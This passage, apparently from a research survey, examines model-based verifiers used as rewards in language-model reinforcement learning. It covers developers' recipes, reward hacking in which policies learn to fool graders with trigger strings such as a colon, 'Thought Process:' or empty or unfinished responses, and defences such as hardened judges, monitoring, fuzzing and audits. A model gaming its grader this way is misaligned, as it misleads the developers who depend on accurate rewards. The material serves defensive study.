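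ByteDance's first checker, Seed-Verifier, receives a question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, along with human-written grading principles. It outputs YES if the two answers have the same mathematical meaning and NO if they don't. The team notes that its judgments can be inconsistent. For example, if the reference answer is 2¹⁹ and the policy answers 524288, which is the same number, Seed-Verifier might accept the answer on one occasion and reject it on another, so the same correct answer would earn the reward only some of the time.

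The team therefore trained a second checker, Seed-Thinking-Verifier, which writes a detailed comparison before its verdict. It treated verification as another task with a checkable answer and trained the checker on it alongside mathematics problems. The team reports these accuracies:

| Checker | On training examples | On 456 difficult cases labelled by people |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-Verifier | Over 98% | 82.7% |
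| Seed-Thinking-Verifier | Over 99% | 99.3% |

On the difficult cases, Seed-Verifier made about 79 mistakes and Seed-Thinking-Verifier made about three. The comparison favours the newer checker because the team chose cases that Seed-Verifier could not handle consistently. Seed-Thinking-Verifier may have trouble with other cases.

The accuracies also combine false positives with false negatives. If accuracy stayed at 98% during reinforcement learning, half of the responses were wrong, and every checker error was a false positive, the false positive rate would be 4%. Random errors at that rate would hardly slow training. But even with an average rate that low, the checker could accept a trigger response nearly every time.

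Seed-Verifier reads the reference answer, but ByteDance's team still lists reward hacking first among the checker's three major issues, ahead of inconsistent verdicts and failures on unusual cases. The team argues that a checker without written reasoning leaves loopholes and that detailed reasoning makes them harder to exploit. The team describes no incident and gives no rate, so the list is weak evidence about how often exploitation happened.

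The proposed remedy conflicts with Huang and colleagues' suggestion that xVerify was resistant partly because it writes no reasoning. It also fits poorly with Zhao and colleagues' probe, where reasoning had mixed effects. These results are compatible if a grader's training matters more than whether it writes out its reasoning. Zhao and colleagues prompted general models to reason, whereas ByteDance trained its checker to reason about whether answers match. Running the trigger responses from the static probes through Seed-Thinking-Verifier would test this explanation.

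The report is unclear about which checker supplied the rewards. It names Seed-Verifier when describing the training data, but when describing the rewards it presents Seed-Thinking-Verifier as worth the considerable computation it requires, because precise rewards are crucial for teaching the policy to reason.

Before reinforcement learning, ByteDance's team also used Seed-Verifier to select correct responses for supervised fine-tuning. The team drew the questions for both stages from the same pool. If the verifier accepts a wrong response, as in the example with the colon, that response becomes more common in the fine-tuning data. The policy may then already produce it more often when reinforcement learning begins with the same verifier supplying the reward. Egashira and colleagues found that a trigger's initial frequency can determine whether training amplifies it. People wrote or guided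 the first examples in ByteDance's pipeline, which should have kept obviously empty responses rare.

### StepFun's recipe for science and mathematics

Ten months later, the Chinese company StepFun described a similar division in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), which separates reinforcement learning into verifiable and non-verifiable tasks. Among the verifiable tasks, programs check logic, instruction following and code, while model-based verifiers check STEM tasks. "RLVR" in this report therefore refers to training in which a model supplies some of the rewards.

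For reasoning tasks, each round of training uses 256 questions with 16 responses each, or 4,096 responses. When the policy finishes a response to a STEM question, the verifier grades it, and the verdict becomes the reward. Some responses reach the length limit before they finish and often contain no final answer. A simple pipeline would give these 0. StepFun's team instead used

reward = V(last state) if the response hit the limit, and the verifier's reward otherwise,

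where V is a value model, a learned model that estimates how much reward a partly written response will go on to earn. The team argues that a 0 would treat an unfinished solution as a wrong one and discourage long reasoning. With this change, training remained stable even when the limit cut off 20% of the responses.

The value model is a second learned component in a reward described as verifiable, and it is used when the verifier has no finished answer to judge. If its estimates were too high, a policy could increase its reward by writing until it reached the length limit. The team found that the change helped particularly on competition problems, where long responses are most common, which suggests that the policy did not exploit the value model on a large scale.

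StepFun's team also compared its STEM verifiers with plain Math-Verify over 450 training steps on an internal model. Results were 2.0% better on average with the model-based verifiers, close to the 2.3-point gain that Huang and colleagues measured with a fallback. It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from using a model as the verifier, because Math-Verify accepted far more equivalent answers in one of Xin's configurations than in the other. A developer who started with the weaker configuration could have improved results by changing a setting.

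The number of steps also matters, because Huang and colleagues' policy began to exploit its checker on DeepScaleR only at about step 450. StepFun's comparison may have covered more or less training than theirs, since steps in different pipelines are not equivalent, but it was not designed to detect a late collapse. The results of StepFun's main training run are somewhat reassuring. The team reports a steady rise in reward, which Moya and colleagues proved is not enough to rule out false positives, but it also reports a gain of 10.6% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles whose answers a program can compare exactly.

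### Rewards for tasks without a single answer

Outside mathematics, science and code, models supply most of the reward in these recipes. StepFun's team trained a reasoning model to compare each response with a fixed reference response, and based the reward on the model's confidence that the new response was better. The grader's score included a penalty for length, and responses with invented citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language received no reward. The team also trained another model to detect when the grader chose the right response for bad reasons, and lowered the grader's training reward when it did. In a 200-step test, this improved results on every benchmark by 0.5% to 3%.

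Alibaba's Qwen team used three kinds of reward for more than 20 types of task, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Rules scored responses on tasks such as following instructions and formats. For other tasks, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored the response against a reference answer. When there was no reference answer, a reward model trained on human preferences scored the response. The team says well-designed rules are highly precise and prevent reward hacking.

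Qwen2.5-72B is also the judge that rewarded "Thought Process:" in the collapsed run that Zhao and colleagues later published. Qwen3's training did not necessarily collapse in the same way. The Qwen team may have used a more protective prompt, and an extensively trained policy could have earned plenty of reward by answering properly. Still, a leading developer used rewards from a model that accepted most trigger responses in a static probe, even with the reference answer in its prompt.

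The Chinese developer Zhipu combined three kinds of reward in the general stage of training for *GLM-5* (2026), so that each could compensate for the others' weaknesses. Rules are precise but cover only what a program can express. Outcome reward models, which output a single learned score for a response, give steady scores quickly, but the policy can more easily exploit superficial features that these models reward. Generative reward models, which write out an evaluation, are harder to exploit in this way, but their judgements vary more.

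This trade-off is sensible if the extra variation is random, since random errors do less harm than systematic ones. The claim that generative graders are more robust is less well supported. In Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric runs, GPT-4o-mini wrote an explanation for every verdict, and the policy still learned to get undeserved credit from it.

Developers of research agents disagree about partial credit. *DR Tulu* (2025), an open recipe for models that search for information and write long answers with citations, uses a judge model to score each rubric criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. Its developers argue that concrete criteria leave less room for the judge's biases and give more consistent scores. StepFun started with a similar scale for its report-writing agent but found that the middle category often disagreed with experts' preferences. It converted the three categories into two and reports faster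 learning as a result. Mahmoud and colleagues also found that partly satisfied criteria made up the largest group of grading errors, so middle scores are a natural place to look for undeserved reward.

In *AgentOmnia* (2026), a recipe for training agents, a program sends each response to rules, a rubric-based grader or both, depending on the task. If a rule fails to execute, a language model evaluates the response again. This fallback is narrower than the one Huang and colleagues studied, because the model does not step in when a rule runs properly and rejects a response.

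The developers call this arrangement a safeguard, and it does keep a correct response from losing its reward because of a software error. But the policy could also exploit it by producing output that the rules can't process, which would move its response from a strict grader to a more lenient one. Badly formed output is a common cause of crashes, and crashes were the main cause of failure for one checker in Xin's audit. Returning 0 for crashes that the response caused would prevent this exploit, though the pipeline would have to distinguish them from ordinary technical faults.

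### DeepSeek's change of method

DeepSeek's newest recipe differs most from its earlier one on tasks that are hard to verify. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which covers models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters, the company still uses rules and test cases to grade tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, it replaced the conventional reward model, which gives a single learned score, with a generative reward model that evaluates responses using rubrics. The policy itself serves as this reward model, and reinforcement learning improves both its responses and its judgments.

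Using the policy as the grader addresses one of the objections in *DeepSeek-R1*, that retraining a separate reward model takes extra resources. It also means that every update to the policy changes the grader. DeepSeek's researchers say that the policy's reasoning ability makes the scoring highly robust and that they needed only a small, varied set of human annotations. They give no error rate with that claim.

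A network that has learned to write in a certain style may also have learned to score that style highly, in which case its scores would not correct the habit. The human annotations give it some outside information, but the description omits how many there were and how often the researchers renewed them.

Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on open-ended requests with three graders. Two were conventional reward models that output a single score. The third was a prompted Qwen3-8B, so the policy and grader came from the same model.

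| Grader in training | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2.0, unadjusted | Arena-Hard 2.0, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 63.1 | 65.1 | 22.4 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 70.9 | 71.2 | 25.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 68.6 | 72.3 | 26.4 |
| Prompted Qwen3-8B | 71.4 | 77.1 | 32.7 |

The prompted model gave the best results in every column, so using a copy of the policy's starting model as the grader did not prevent improvement. Its lead on AlpacaEval shrinks from about 5 points to half a point after adjusting for length, which suggests that longer responses explain most of the lead. Language models judge both benchmarks, and they may favor the same kinds of responses as the grader. The experiment supports replacing single-score reward models with generative ones to improve performance, but it is much weaker evidence that a policy can't exploit the generative models.

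In DeepSeek's pipeline, these rewards reach the final model indirectly. The researchers first train separate specialists with reinforcement learning, then train one model to match the specialists' output probabilities on its own responses, a technique called on-policy distillation. This step replaces the earlier stage in which one policy trained on a mixture of rewards. Distillation needs no grader, so the final model has no direct incentive to exploit one, but it could still pick up flawed behavior from a specialist that had learned to exploit its grader.

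### The recipes compared

The table sets out who or what decides the reward in each recipe. It leaves out graders that developers used only to filter data.

| Recipe | What programs decide | What models decide | Stated reason or protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Mathematics, code and logic | Helpfulness and safety | Avoids neural rewards for reasoning because of reward hacking |
| *AceReason-Nemotron* | Mathematics and code | Nothing in the described recipe | Fixed software versions for accurate comparison |
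| *Seed1.5-Thinking* | Code and logic puzzles | STEM answers, and preferences for open-ended tasks | A reasoning checker, partly to make hacking harder |
| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | Format, instructions and reasoning tasks | Agreement with a reference, and preferences | Rules prevent hacking where they apply |
| *DR Tulu* | Not described here | Rubric criteria for long answers | Concrete criteria reduce judge bias |
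| *Step 3.5 Flash* | Logic, instructions and code | STEM answers, search results, reports and preferences | 2.0% gain over Math-Verify; checks on the grader's reasoning |
| *GLM-5*, general stage | Whatever fixed rules can express | Single-score and written evaluations | Mixing reward types to offset their weaknesses |
| *AgentOmnia* | Schema and matching checks | Rubrics, and cases in which a rule fails to run | Every response receives a score |
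| *DeepSeek-V4* | Tasks that are easy to verify | Rubric-based scores for other tasks | The policy's own reasoning makes scoring robust |

Developers publish these details inconsistently. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the recipes for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, and notes that developers often document them only partially. StepFun reports the gain from its STEM verifiers but not which model is behind them, and leaves further detail to an appendix. ByteDance reports unusually specific accuracies but does not separate wrongly accepted answers from wrongly rejected ones.

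A reader who knows only that a developer used a "model-based verifier" can't tell which of the published failures might apply.

The reports also describe runs that produced a model worth releasing. If a policy collapsed into outputting single symbols, the developer would probably have repaired the grader and restarted training, and might never have mentioned the collapse. The absence of a reported collapse is therefore poor evidence that none occurred. These recipes are not a representative sample of the industry, and they offer no evidence about how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google grade responses during training.

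### Whether verifiers replaced learned rewards

The claim that developers replaced learned rewards with verifiers holds best for code and logic puzzles, where programs decide the reward in the recipes from DeepSeek, ByteDance and StepFun. For mathematics, NVIDIA used programs, as did DeepSeek in its R1 recipe, while ByteDance and StepFun preferred a model, citing accuracy. All the recipes in the table that cover open-ended tasks still use a model for them. The main change by 2026 is that models that write evaluations have partly replaced reward models that give a single score.

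A defender of the claim could accept all this and argue, with good reason, that a grader with a reference answer is a different kind of component from a preference reward model. ByteDance used its checker to determine whether two expressions have the same mathematical meaning, which is a question with a definite answer. Experts had reviewed suspicious references in advance, so the standard came from outside the model. A stored reference answer, which a preference score lacks, also makes mistakes easier to find later, because anyone can regrade the same responses with a different checker.

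Test scores also suggest that the finished models had not collapsed into giving empty responses. ByteDance's model scored 86.7% on AIME 2024, where every answer is a whole number that a program can check. A policy that gave empty responses would have scored close to zero. The result does not rule out a more selective exploit. A policy could solve competition problems, because it can earn the reward that way, and still give misleading answers to physics questions that it can't solve and that the checker struggles to grade.

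The strength of the argument also depends on how much of the verdict the reference determines. A reference of 524288 determines almost all of it. In one prompt that Aggarwal and colleagues used, the reference is only additional context, and the grader still has to evaluate the entire response. The Qwen team's reference-based scores may fall anywhere between these cases, depending on the task. DeepSeek's newest grader uses rubrics, which specify what to look for but don't give the right answer.

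Even for short answers, the reference protects the reward from hacking only if the grader uses it. This is presumably why ByteDance listed reward hacking as a problem and used more computation on a checker that has to write out its comparison.

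## Repairs and monitoring that have been tested

ByteDance replaced a checker that it considered open to hacking, but published no training run showing that the new one was harder to hack. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. Most of the other evidence comes from fixed responses, which can show that a repair blocks known triggers but not how a policy will behave after the repair.

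### Retraining the checker on responses that fooled it

Zhao and colleagues retrained a checker on examples of empty talk. They drew 20,000 questions from the 160,000 examples behind Su and colleagues' checker and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write a solution to each. They kept only the first sentence, which typically announces what the solution will do, and labelled it incorrect. After confirming no overlap with the ten triggers in their probe, they fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, which they called Master-RM, on all 180,000 examples.

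Both versions rejected nearly every trigger. Among the exceptions, the 7-billion-parameter version accepted a colon on 2.9% of NaturalReasoning questions, and the 32-billion version accepted a comma on 5.1%. The smaller model still agreed closely with people on ordinary responses (a kappa of 0.90), so it had not learned to reject everything.

The added sentences account for only part of the improvement. Su and colleagues' checker, fine-tuned from the same 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary labelled answers, already accepted only 1.1% of the triggers, compared with 12.6% for a general Qwen2.5-7B judge. That fine-tuning had therefore probably removed most of the weakness.

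The additions also did little against unfamiliar triggers. Li and colleagues tried the strings from their automated search on both checkers and counted a question as a failure if any string worked. On MATH, the failure rate was 10.8% for Su and colleagues' checker and 9.6% for Master-RM. On each of the other three datasets, the two checkers' failure rates differed by less than half a percentage point.

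According to Gupta and Joshi, researchers have tested Master-RM only offline. A policy trained against it might find nothing to exploit, or it might find one of the strings that still fool it.

### A hardened judge in twenty training runs

Li and colleagues tested a retrained judge in reinforcement learning. They built 10,000 examples, half with correct answers in untidy formatting and half with responses the judge should reject, including bare trigger strings, realistic wrong answers, and triggers inside plausible solutions. They used these examples to train a small set of additional weights for Qwen3-30B, the judge that their policies had exploited. They then repeated the earlier experiment with the same 0.5-billion-parameter policy and ten random seeds per dataset.

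| Measure | MATH, original judge | MATH, hardened judge | GSM8K, original judge | GSM8K, hardened judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean false positives per run | 655 | 42 | 665 | 27 |
| Median false positives per run | 168 | 40 | 86 | 17 |
| Runs with at least 200 false positives | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Share of rewarded responses that were correct | 52.5% | 87.9% | 78.6% | 96.7% |
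| Share of all responses that were correct | 15.4% | 19.0% | 6.2% | 12.8% |

The medians still fell by about 80%, and they are the fairer comparison because a few very bad runs inflate the original judge's means. If the two datasets carry the same risk of collapse, 20 runs without one rule out a collapse rate above about 14% at the 5% significance level.

Even after hardening, responses shrank to an average of fewer than 30 words in two of the ten MATH runs, and one GSM8K run ended with empty responses. The judge now rejected nearly all empty responses, so these policies were not earning undeserved reward. They may have been stuck because a group in which every response earns 0 produces no update.

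A one-line program that refuses reward for empty responses might have achieved some of the same benefit as hardening the judge. Of the 13,190 false positives under the original judge, 11,594 were empty responses, and hardening reduced that number to 74. The program would have blocked all 11,594. The policy might then have learned to use another trigger, which a retrained judge is more likely to reject than the program is.

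To see what the hardened judges still accepted, Li and colleagues repeated their search with a new random seed and kept 3,954 strings that the first search hadn't found. For 8.75% to 31% of questions, depending on the judge, at least one of these strings worked. The rate was 10.25% for the judge used in training. A single string would succeed less often, and a search run directly against the hardened judges found nothing that worked, but the judges still have some weaknesses that a policy could find by sampling millions of responses.

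The choice of training examples mattered more than their number. Omni-Judge, a Llama-based grader, accepted at least one string from other model families on 30.4% of questions. Training it on a random sample of strings from its own family left that rate at 32.3%, because most of the strings were either short ordinary text or imitated chat headers. Li and colleagues then sorted the strings into nine types and gave each type equal weight, which reduced the rate to 10.0%.

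Using only ten strings, spread across the types, gave 4.0%, while using fifty, 41 of them from just two types, gave 99.9%, far worse than no repair. Each result comes from one training run, but they are a reason not to assume that adding every known trigger to the training set improves the judge.

Filtering the responses takes less compute than retraining, but it worked for only one of these judges. When Li and colleagues left out strings with special markers, role names or verdict words, the rate for Omni-Judge fell from 30.4% to 1.4%. For Qwen3-30B it fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary text such as "Okay," also fooled that judge.

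### Changing what the checker reads and outputs

Developers can also change what the checker does. The option with the most direct support is a discriminative checker, which outputs a verdict without written reasoning. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy with xVerify, a checker of this kind, the policy did not exploit it. The format alone does not explain this result, because policies repeatedly exploited Qwen3-30B when Li and colleagues read its verdict from a single word. A more accurate checker also does not guarantee a much better policy. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify is far more accurate than Math-Verify as a classifier but improved results by only 0.8 points when it supplied the reward.

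Another option is to give the checker only the extracted answer. This keeps out phrases added after the answer box and unfinished solutions that the checker might complete in its own reasoning. The earlier runs with General-Verifier are consistent with this idea, since the reported exploitation occurred where it apparently read the policy's working. But neither Li and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues trained a policy against General-Verifier both with and without the working. The extracted answer can also contain the trigger, as happened with the random strings in Huang and colleagues' runs.

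Giving no reward when answer extraction fails stops a blank response before it reaches a grader model. The closest measurement of this repair's effect comes from rule-based checkers. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) started with a deliberately faulty mathematics checker that took the first number anywhere in a response as the answer. It accepted 100 of 120 wrong responses. Requiring an explicit marker for the final answer reduced this to 28, and tightening the numeric comparison reduced it to zero.

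Ray compared Math-Verify with a stricter final-answer checker on 100 responses, of which 40 were correct. Both accepted all 40, although the usual objection to stricter extraction is that it rejects correct answers in unexpected formats. Math-Verify also accepted ten wrong responses that mentioned the right value in passing, which the stricter checker rejected. The stricter checker failed to parse 14 more responses than Math-Verify did, but all of those were wrong. A policy that has not yet learned the format would probably lose some rewards for correct answers, but this sample was too small and artificial to show that.

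Developers can also limit when a learned grader affects the reward. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that uses a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Policies exploited this model when it supplied the whole reward, but not when the pipeline used it only for questions on which every response had failed. Its scores are then never compared with those of a correct response. A model fallback restricted in this way could still reward a lone colon on the hardest questions, where nothing else earns a reward.

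### Using a stronger grader

A more accurate grader can train a better policy. Gupta and Joshi report that the policy's best reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. In another comparison, judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

Neither result establishes a safe level of accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with people on ordinary responses, yet it rewarded "Thought Process:" until a policy wrote little else. In the rubric experiments, the stronger grader prevented the steady rise in undeserved credit but could not make up for what the rubrics left out. Narrower additions can fix a known exploit. For example, Froger and colleagues added a style check to stop their agent from answering in tangled code.

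### Correcting for known error rates

Instead of improving the verifier, a developer can adjust the update to allow for its mistakes. If errors are random and their rates are known, a backward correction replaces each reward r with

r̂ = (r − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻).

The model-based MATH-500 checker described earlier accepted 33.6% of wrong responses and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. With these rates, an accepted response gets a reward of 1.32 and a rejected one gets −0.67. Correct responses then average 1 and wrong ones average 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. But the distance between the two rewards has doubled, so each reward is noisier. The noise grows without limit as J, the denominator, approaches zero.

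GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, which would undo this correction by removing any shift or rescaling. Researchers therefore apply the correction after this normalization. Egashira and colleagues say the correction that Cai and colleagues proposed effectively changes the learning rate.

A forward correction needs only the false negative rate, ρ⁻. One version multiplies the update for an accepted response by ρ⁻ and the update for a rejected one by ρ⁻ − 1. The average weight is then 0 for correct responses and −J for wrong ones, so training lowers the probability of wrong responses only. To estimate ρ⁻ during training, Cai and colleagues had a small verifier recheck about 10% of the responses that the rules rejected.

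Gupta and Joshi report that this method scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction, when the false negatives depended on the answer's format. With real verifiers, it gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward. Another correction gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics with reward models whose error rates researchers had measured on labelled examples. The forward correction failed, even with the true error rates, when the wrong reference answers followed the policy's typical mistakes.

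Nobody has tested these corrections on an exploitable false positive, and the arithmetic suggests that they would not help. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct response and every response that is just a colon, and rejects everything else. With no false negatives, the backward correction gives each accepted response (1 − ρ⁺)/(1 − ρ⁺), which equals 1. The colon keeps its full reward however accurately the developer knows ρ⁺, because the correction uses only the verdict and cannot distinguish a colon from a correct answer. Once colons make up 90% of wrong responses, ρ⁺ is 0.9 and a rejected honest attempt gets −9, which pushes the policy away from honest attempts even harder.

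### Consulting an oracle during training

An oracle can tell them apart, but it is usually too expensive to grade every response. To test how often a run needs an oracle, Egashira and colleagues reused their planted triggers and replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals.

When the fault would otherwise have caused a plateau, using the perfect verifier on one step in ten was mostly enough to keep the policy improving, though training took longer. When the trigger was "python", training at that frequency still collapsed, only slightly more slowly. Preventing the collapse required using the perfect verifier on every second step.

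In most cases, the policy kept producing the trigger even when accuracy recovered. It learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning, which satisfied both verifiers. The faulty verifier then accepted everything and produced no update, so the policy learned only on the oracle's steps. The resulting policy is accurate but still produces the trigger, which would be harmless if the trigger were a word like "Certainly" but less so if it were something like flattery.

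Most tasks in a real pipeline have no perfect verifier. Using GPT-4o instead, at the earlier estimate of about $17 per step, would cost roughly $900 over a 500-step run if it graded every tenth step and $4,400 if it graded every second step. GPT-4o also accepts some of the triggers that fool smaller judges, and if the model being trained used one of those, the steps graded by GPT-4o would reinforce the exploit too.

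### Watching a run for signs of exploitation

Using an oracle only to monitor training costs far less. Huang and colleagues scored responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint, which would cost about $2 at the same price. If 1% of the policy's responses contain a trigger that the checker always accepts, the sample should include about ten of them. Ten false positives are easy to miss in the average reward because false negatives can offset them, but they are easy to see in a list of responses that the checker accepted and the oracle rejected.

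According to Gupta and Joshi, the collapsed MATH runs in Li and colleagues' experiment mostly settled on empty responses within about 170 steps. A check every 50 steps would allow about three chances to notice the collapse in that time.

Some signs of an exploit can be monitored without an oracle. In Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run, response length fell and KL divergence surged. Both are easy to record, and they work as signals when the exploit is a short phrase far from the policy's usual writing.

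Li and colleagues' results for each GSM8K run allow a rough test of a length alarm. They defined length collapse as final responses averaging fewer than 30 words. Three runs with the original judge had at least 200 false positives, and their final responses averaged 0, 34 and 40 words. An alarm at 30 words would have caught only the run that averaged 0. A threshold of 45 words would have caught all three, but it would also have flagged a run with the hardened judge that averaged 37 words and had only 19 false positives.

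Length alarms are even less useful when the exploit adds material. In Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment, the policies that padded their explanations with irrelevant features did not write an unusual number of words, but the number of features they named set them apart from every other run within the first third of training. The researchers had predicted this sign from correlational data before training. Developers who know a checker's weak point can choose a signal to monitor for it, but they would need a broader method for weaknesses they don't know about.

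### Fuzzing a verifier before training

Software testers look for unknown faults by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many altered inputs. Ray applied the method to verifiers in June 2026. He altered responses to simple arithmetic, tool-use and programming tasks, for instance by adding a contradictory answer or printing the expected output without computing it. Both a verifier with known faults and a stricter version of it graded each altered response. Any response that only the faulty version accepted pointed to a possible exploit.

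The faulty verifiers accepted 83% of wrong mathematics responses, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs, while the strict versions accepted none. Ray planted the faults and designed alterations to expose them, which mostly explains these rates. The results for reward-driven search are more informative. A search that used only the rewards found an exploit in the mathematics verifier within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials, and within four attempts in all 100. When Ray used a simple optimiser to select and alter response templates, the faulty mathematics verifier gave an average reward of 0.967, but only 15.4% of the responses were correct by the strict standard.

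Ray did not train a language model or test a model-based checker. Li and colleagues ran a search that is close to fuzzing for judges, and they also ran reinforcement learning, so their results show how well such a test predicts exploitation. For the specialised checkers, the test was wrong in both directions. Its strings fooled Omni-Judge, which the policy never exploited, and almost never fooled General-Verifier, which the policy exploited in every run by leaving solutions unfinished. The search tested short strings, so it could not have found an exploit that depends on a long, incomplete solution. A fuzzer also needs to include truncated solutions and other outputs that a real policy is likely to produce.

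An audit can also measure whether a verifier ranks responses correctly, as Arunkumar and colleagues did before training. One of their verifiers checked only whether an explanation stated the right decision, and it ranked good and bad explanations no better than chance. Training against it changed the policy's true score only slightly, from 0.731 to 0.714, because nearly every response earned the full reward and 137 of 150 steps therefore produced no update. The audit alone might have suggested great damage, so predicting this outcome also required a short pilot run to measure how often the rewards within a group differed.

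### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that developers cannot, in general, detect exploitation from the data that training already produces. Their proof compares two worlds with the same prompts, verifier, starting policy and training algorithm. Every response that the verifier accepts is correct in one world, while some accepted responses are wrong in the other.

Training uses the verifier's rewards and never the true labels, so it produces the same distribution of prompts, responses and rewards in the first world, where the rewards are correct, as in the second, where some are wrong. Any alarm computed from this record must therefore go off equally often in both. If it detects wrong rewards 90% of the time in the second world, it also raises a false alarm 90% of the time in the first.

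Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong doesn't show which ones. Any accepted response could be correct or wrong, with the same record in either case. Moya and colleagues show that any method of labelling the response as correct or wrong has an error probability of at least one half in one of these two cases.

They also show that no repair using the same data can be guaranteed to work. Suppose a correction makes one group of accepted responses less likely. That group could contain the wrong responses, but it could also contain the correct ones, in which case the correction does harm. The argument covers regularisation such as a KL penalty, which depends only on the policy and the verifier.

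The proofs assume a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct response, and a record with no other information about correctness. Real verifiers do reject correct responses, but allowing for that would only add to the possible worlds, so it doesn't help the monitor. The assumption about other information matters more, because it lets the proof include a world in which "{" is the correct answer to an arithmetic question. A person who reads the responses knows that "{" is wrong, and a length alarm relies on a little of the same knowledge, that real solutions are rarely three words long. Such alarms can work, but only to the extent that the assumptions people build into them are correct.

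Moya and colleagues therefore use audits, in which someone checks a sample of accepted responses for correctness. They derive a correction that makes wrong accepted responses less likely and correct ones more likely, if it is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's reinforcement of the errors. In simplified decision problems and with one language model, auditing only some of the responses reduced accepted errors and increased correctness.

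Just detecting that a grader accepts wrong responses can take few audits. If a share q of accepted responses is wrong, the chance that n random audits include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. A 95% chance of finding one requires 59 audits when 5% are wrong and 299 when 1% are wrong.

People can also supply outside knowledge through examples. Gupta and Joshi describe a method for a policy that had learned to overwrite its own evaluator. The method uses contrasting pairs of sentences to find a direction in the policy's internal activations that tracks this shortcut, then reduces the advantage of responses that score high on it. The share of responses that used the exploit fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of programming problems solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. The method requires access to the policy's internals and was tested on only one exploit.

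### Rewards without a checker

VeriFree avoids false verdicts because it uses no checker. The policy writes its reasoning z for a question x. The training program then inserts the reference answer y* and uses the probability that the policy would have written it next, π(y* | x, z), as the reward.

VeriFree does not sample an answer and award 1 or 0. It sets the reward to π(y* | x, z), the probability that the policy gives the reference answer y* after question x and reasoning z. For questions with exactly one acceptable answer string, the average reward is the same as with exact matching. There is no judge for the policy to mislead, and a lone colon in place of the reasoning earns only the probability that the policy would have given the reference answer without working anything out.

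VeriFree brings back the false negatives that led developers to add language models. If the reference is "0.5" and sound reasoning leads the policy to write "1/2" 95% of the time, the reward can't exceed 0.05. Gupta and Joshi interpret VeriFree as trading a model-based checker's false positives for the false negatives of exact matching. Adding equivalent reference answers helped only slightly.

Long references are also a problem because their probability shrinks with each added token. If a reference has 20 tokens and the policy gives each a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole text is only 0.12. RLPR, a related method, uses the average probability per token, which is 0.9 in this example. This makes longer references usable, but probability rewards are still too low for correct paraphrases.

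These methods also need a reference answer, so they can't replace a grader that works from only a rubric or a task description. Papers still use model graders to evaluate these methods, and Gupta and Joshi note that the same method gets different scores in papers that evaluate with different graders.

### The repairs compared

The table separates evidence from reinforcement learning from tests on fixed responses.

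| Repair | Error tested | Evidence inside training |
|---|---|---|
| Master-RM | Ten empty or formulaic responses | None |
| Hardened Qwen3-30B judge | Trigger strings and empty responses | No false-positive collapse in 20 runs with one small policy |
| Discriminative checker | 13 types of trigger response | One run with xVerify, without exploitation |
| Showing only the extracted answer | Text outside the answer | No direct comparison |
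| No reward without an extracted answer | Wrong answers accepted by loose extraction rules | Developers use it, but nobody has isolated its effect |
| Stronger rubric grader | Undeserved credit for criteria | No upward trend in two runs, but flaws in the rubric remained |
| Gradient correction | Random errors and format-dependent false negatives | Gains of 1.2 to 6.7 points with real verifiers; untested on triggers |
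| Perfect verifier on some steps | Planted triggers | One step in ten mostly prevented plateaus; preventing collapse took one in two |
| Correction based on audits | Wrong responses that the verifier accepts | Fewer accepted errors with one language model |
| Fuzzing before training | Planted faults in rule-based programs | No language-model training |
| VeriFree | Avoids the checker's verdicts altogether | Matched or exceeded training with a model-based checker |
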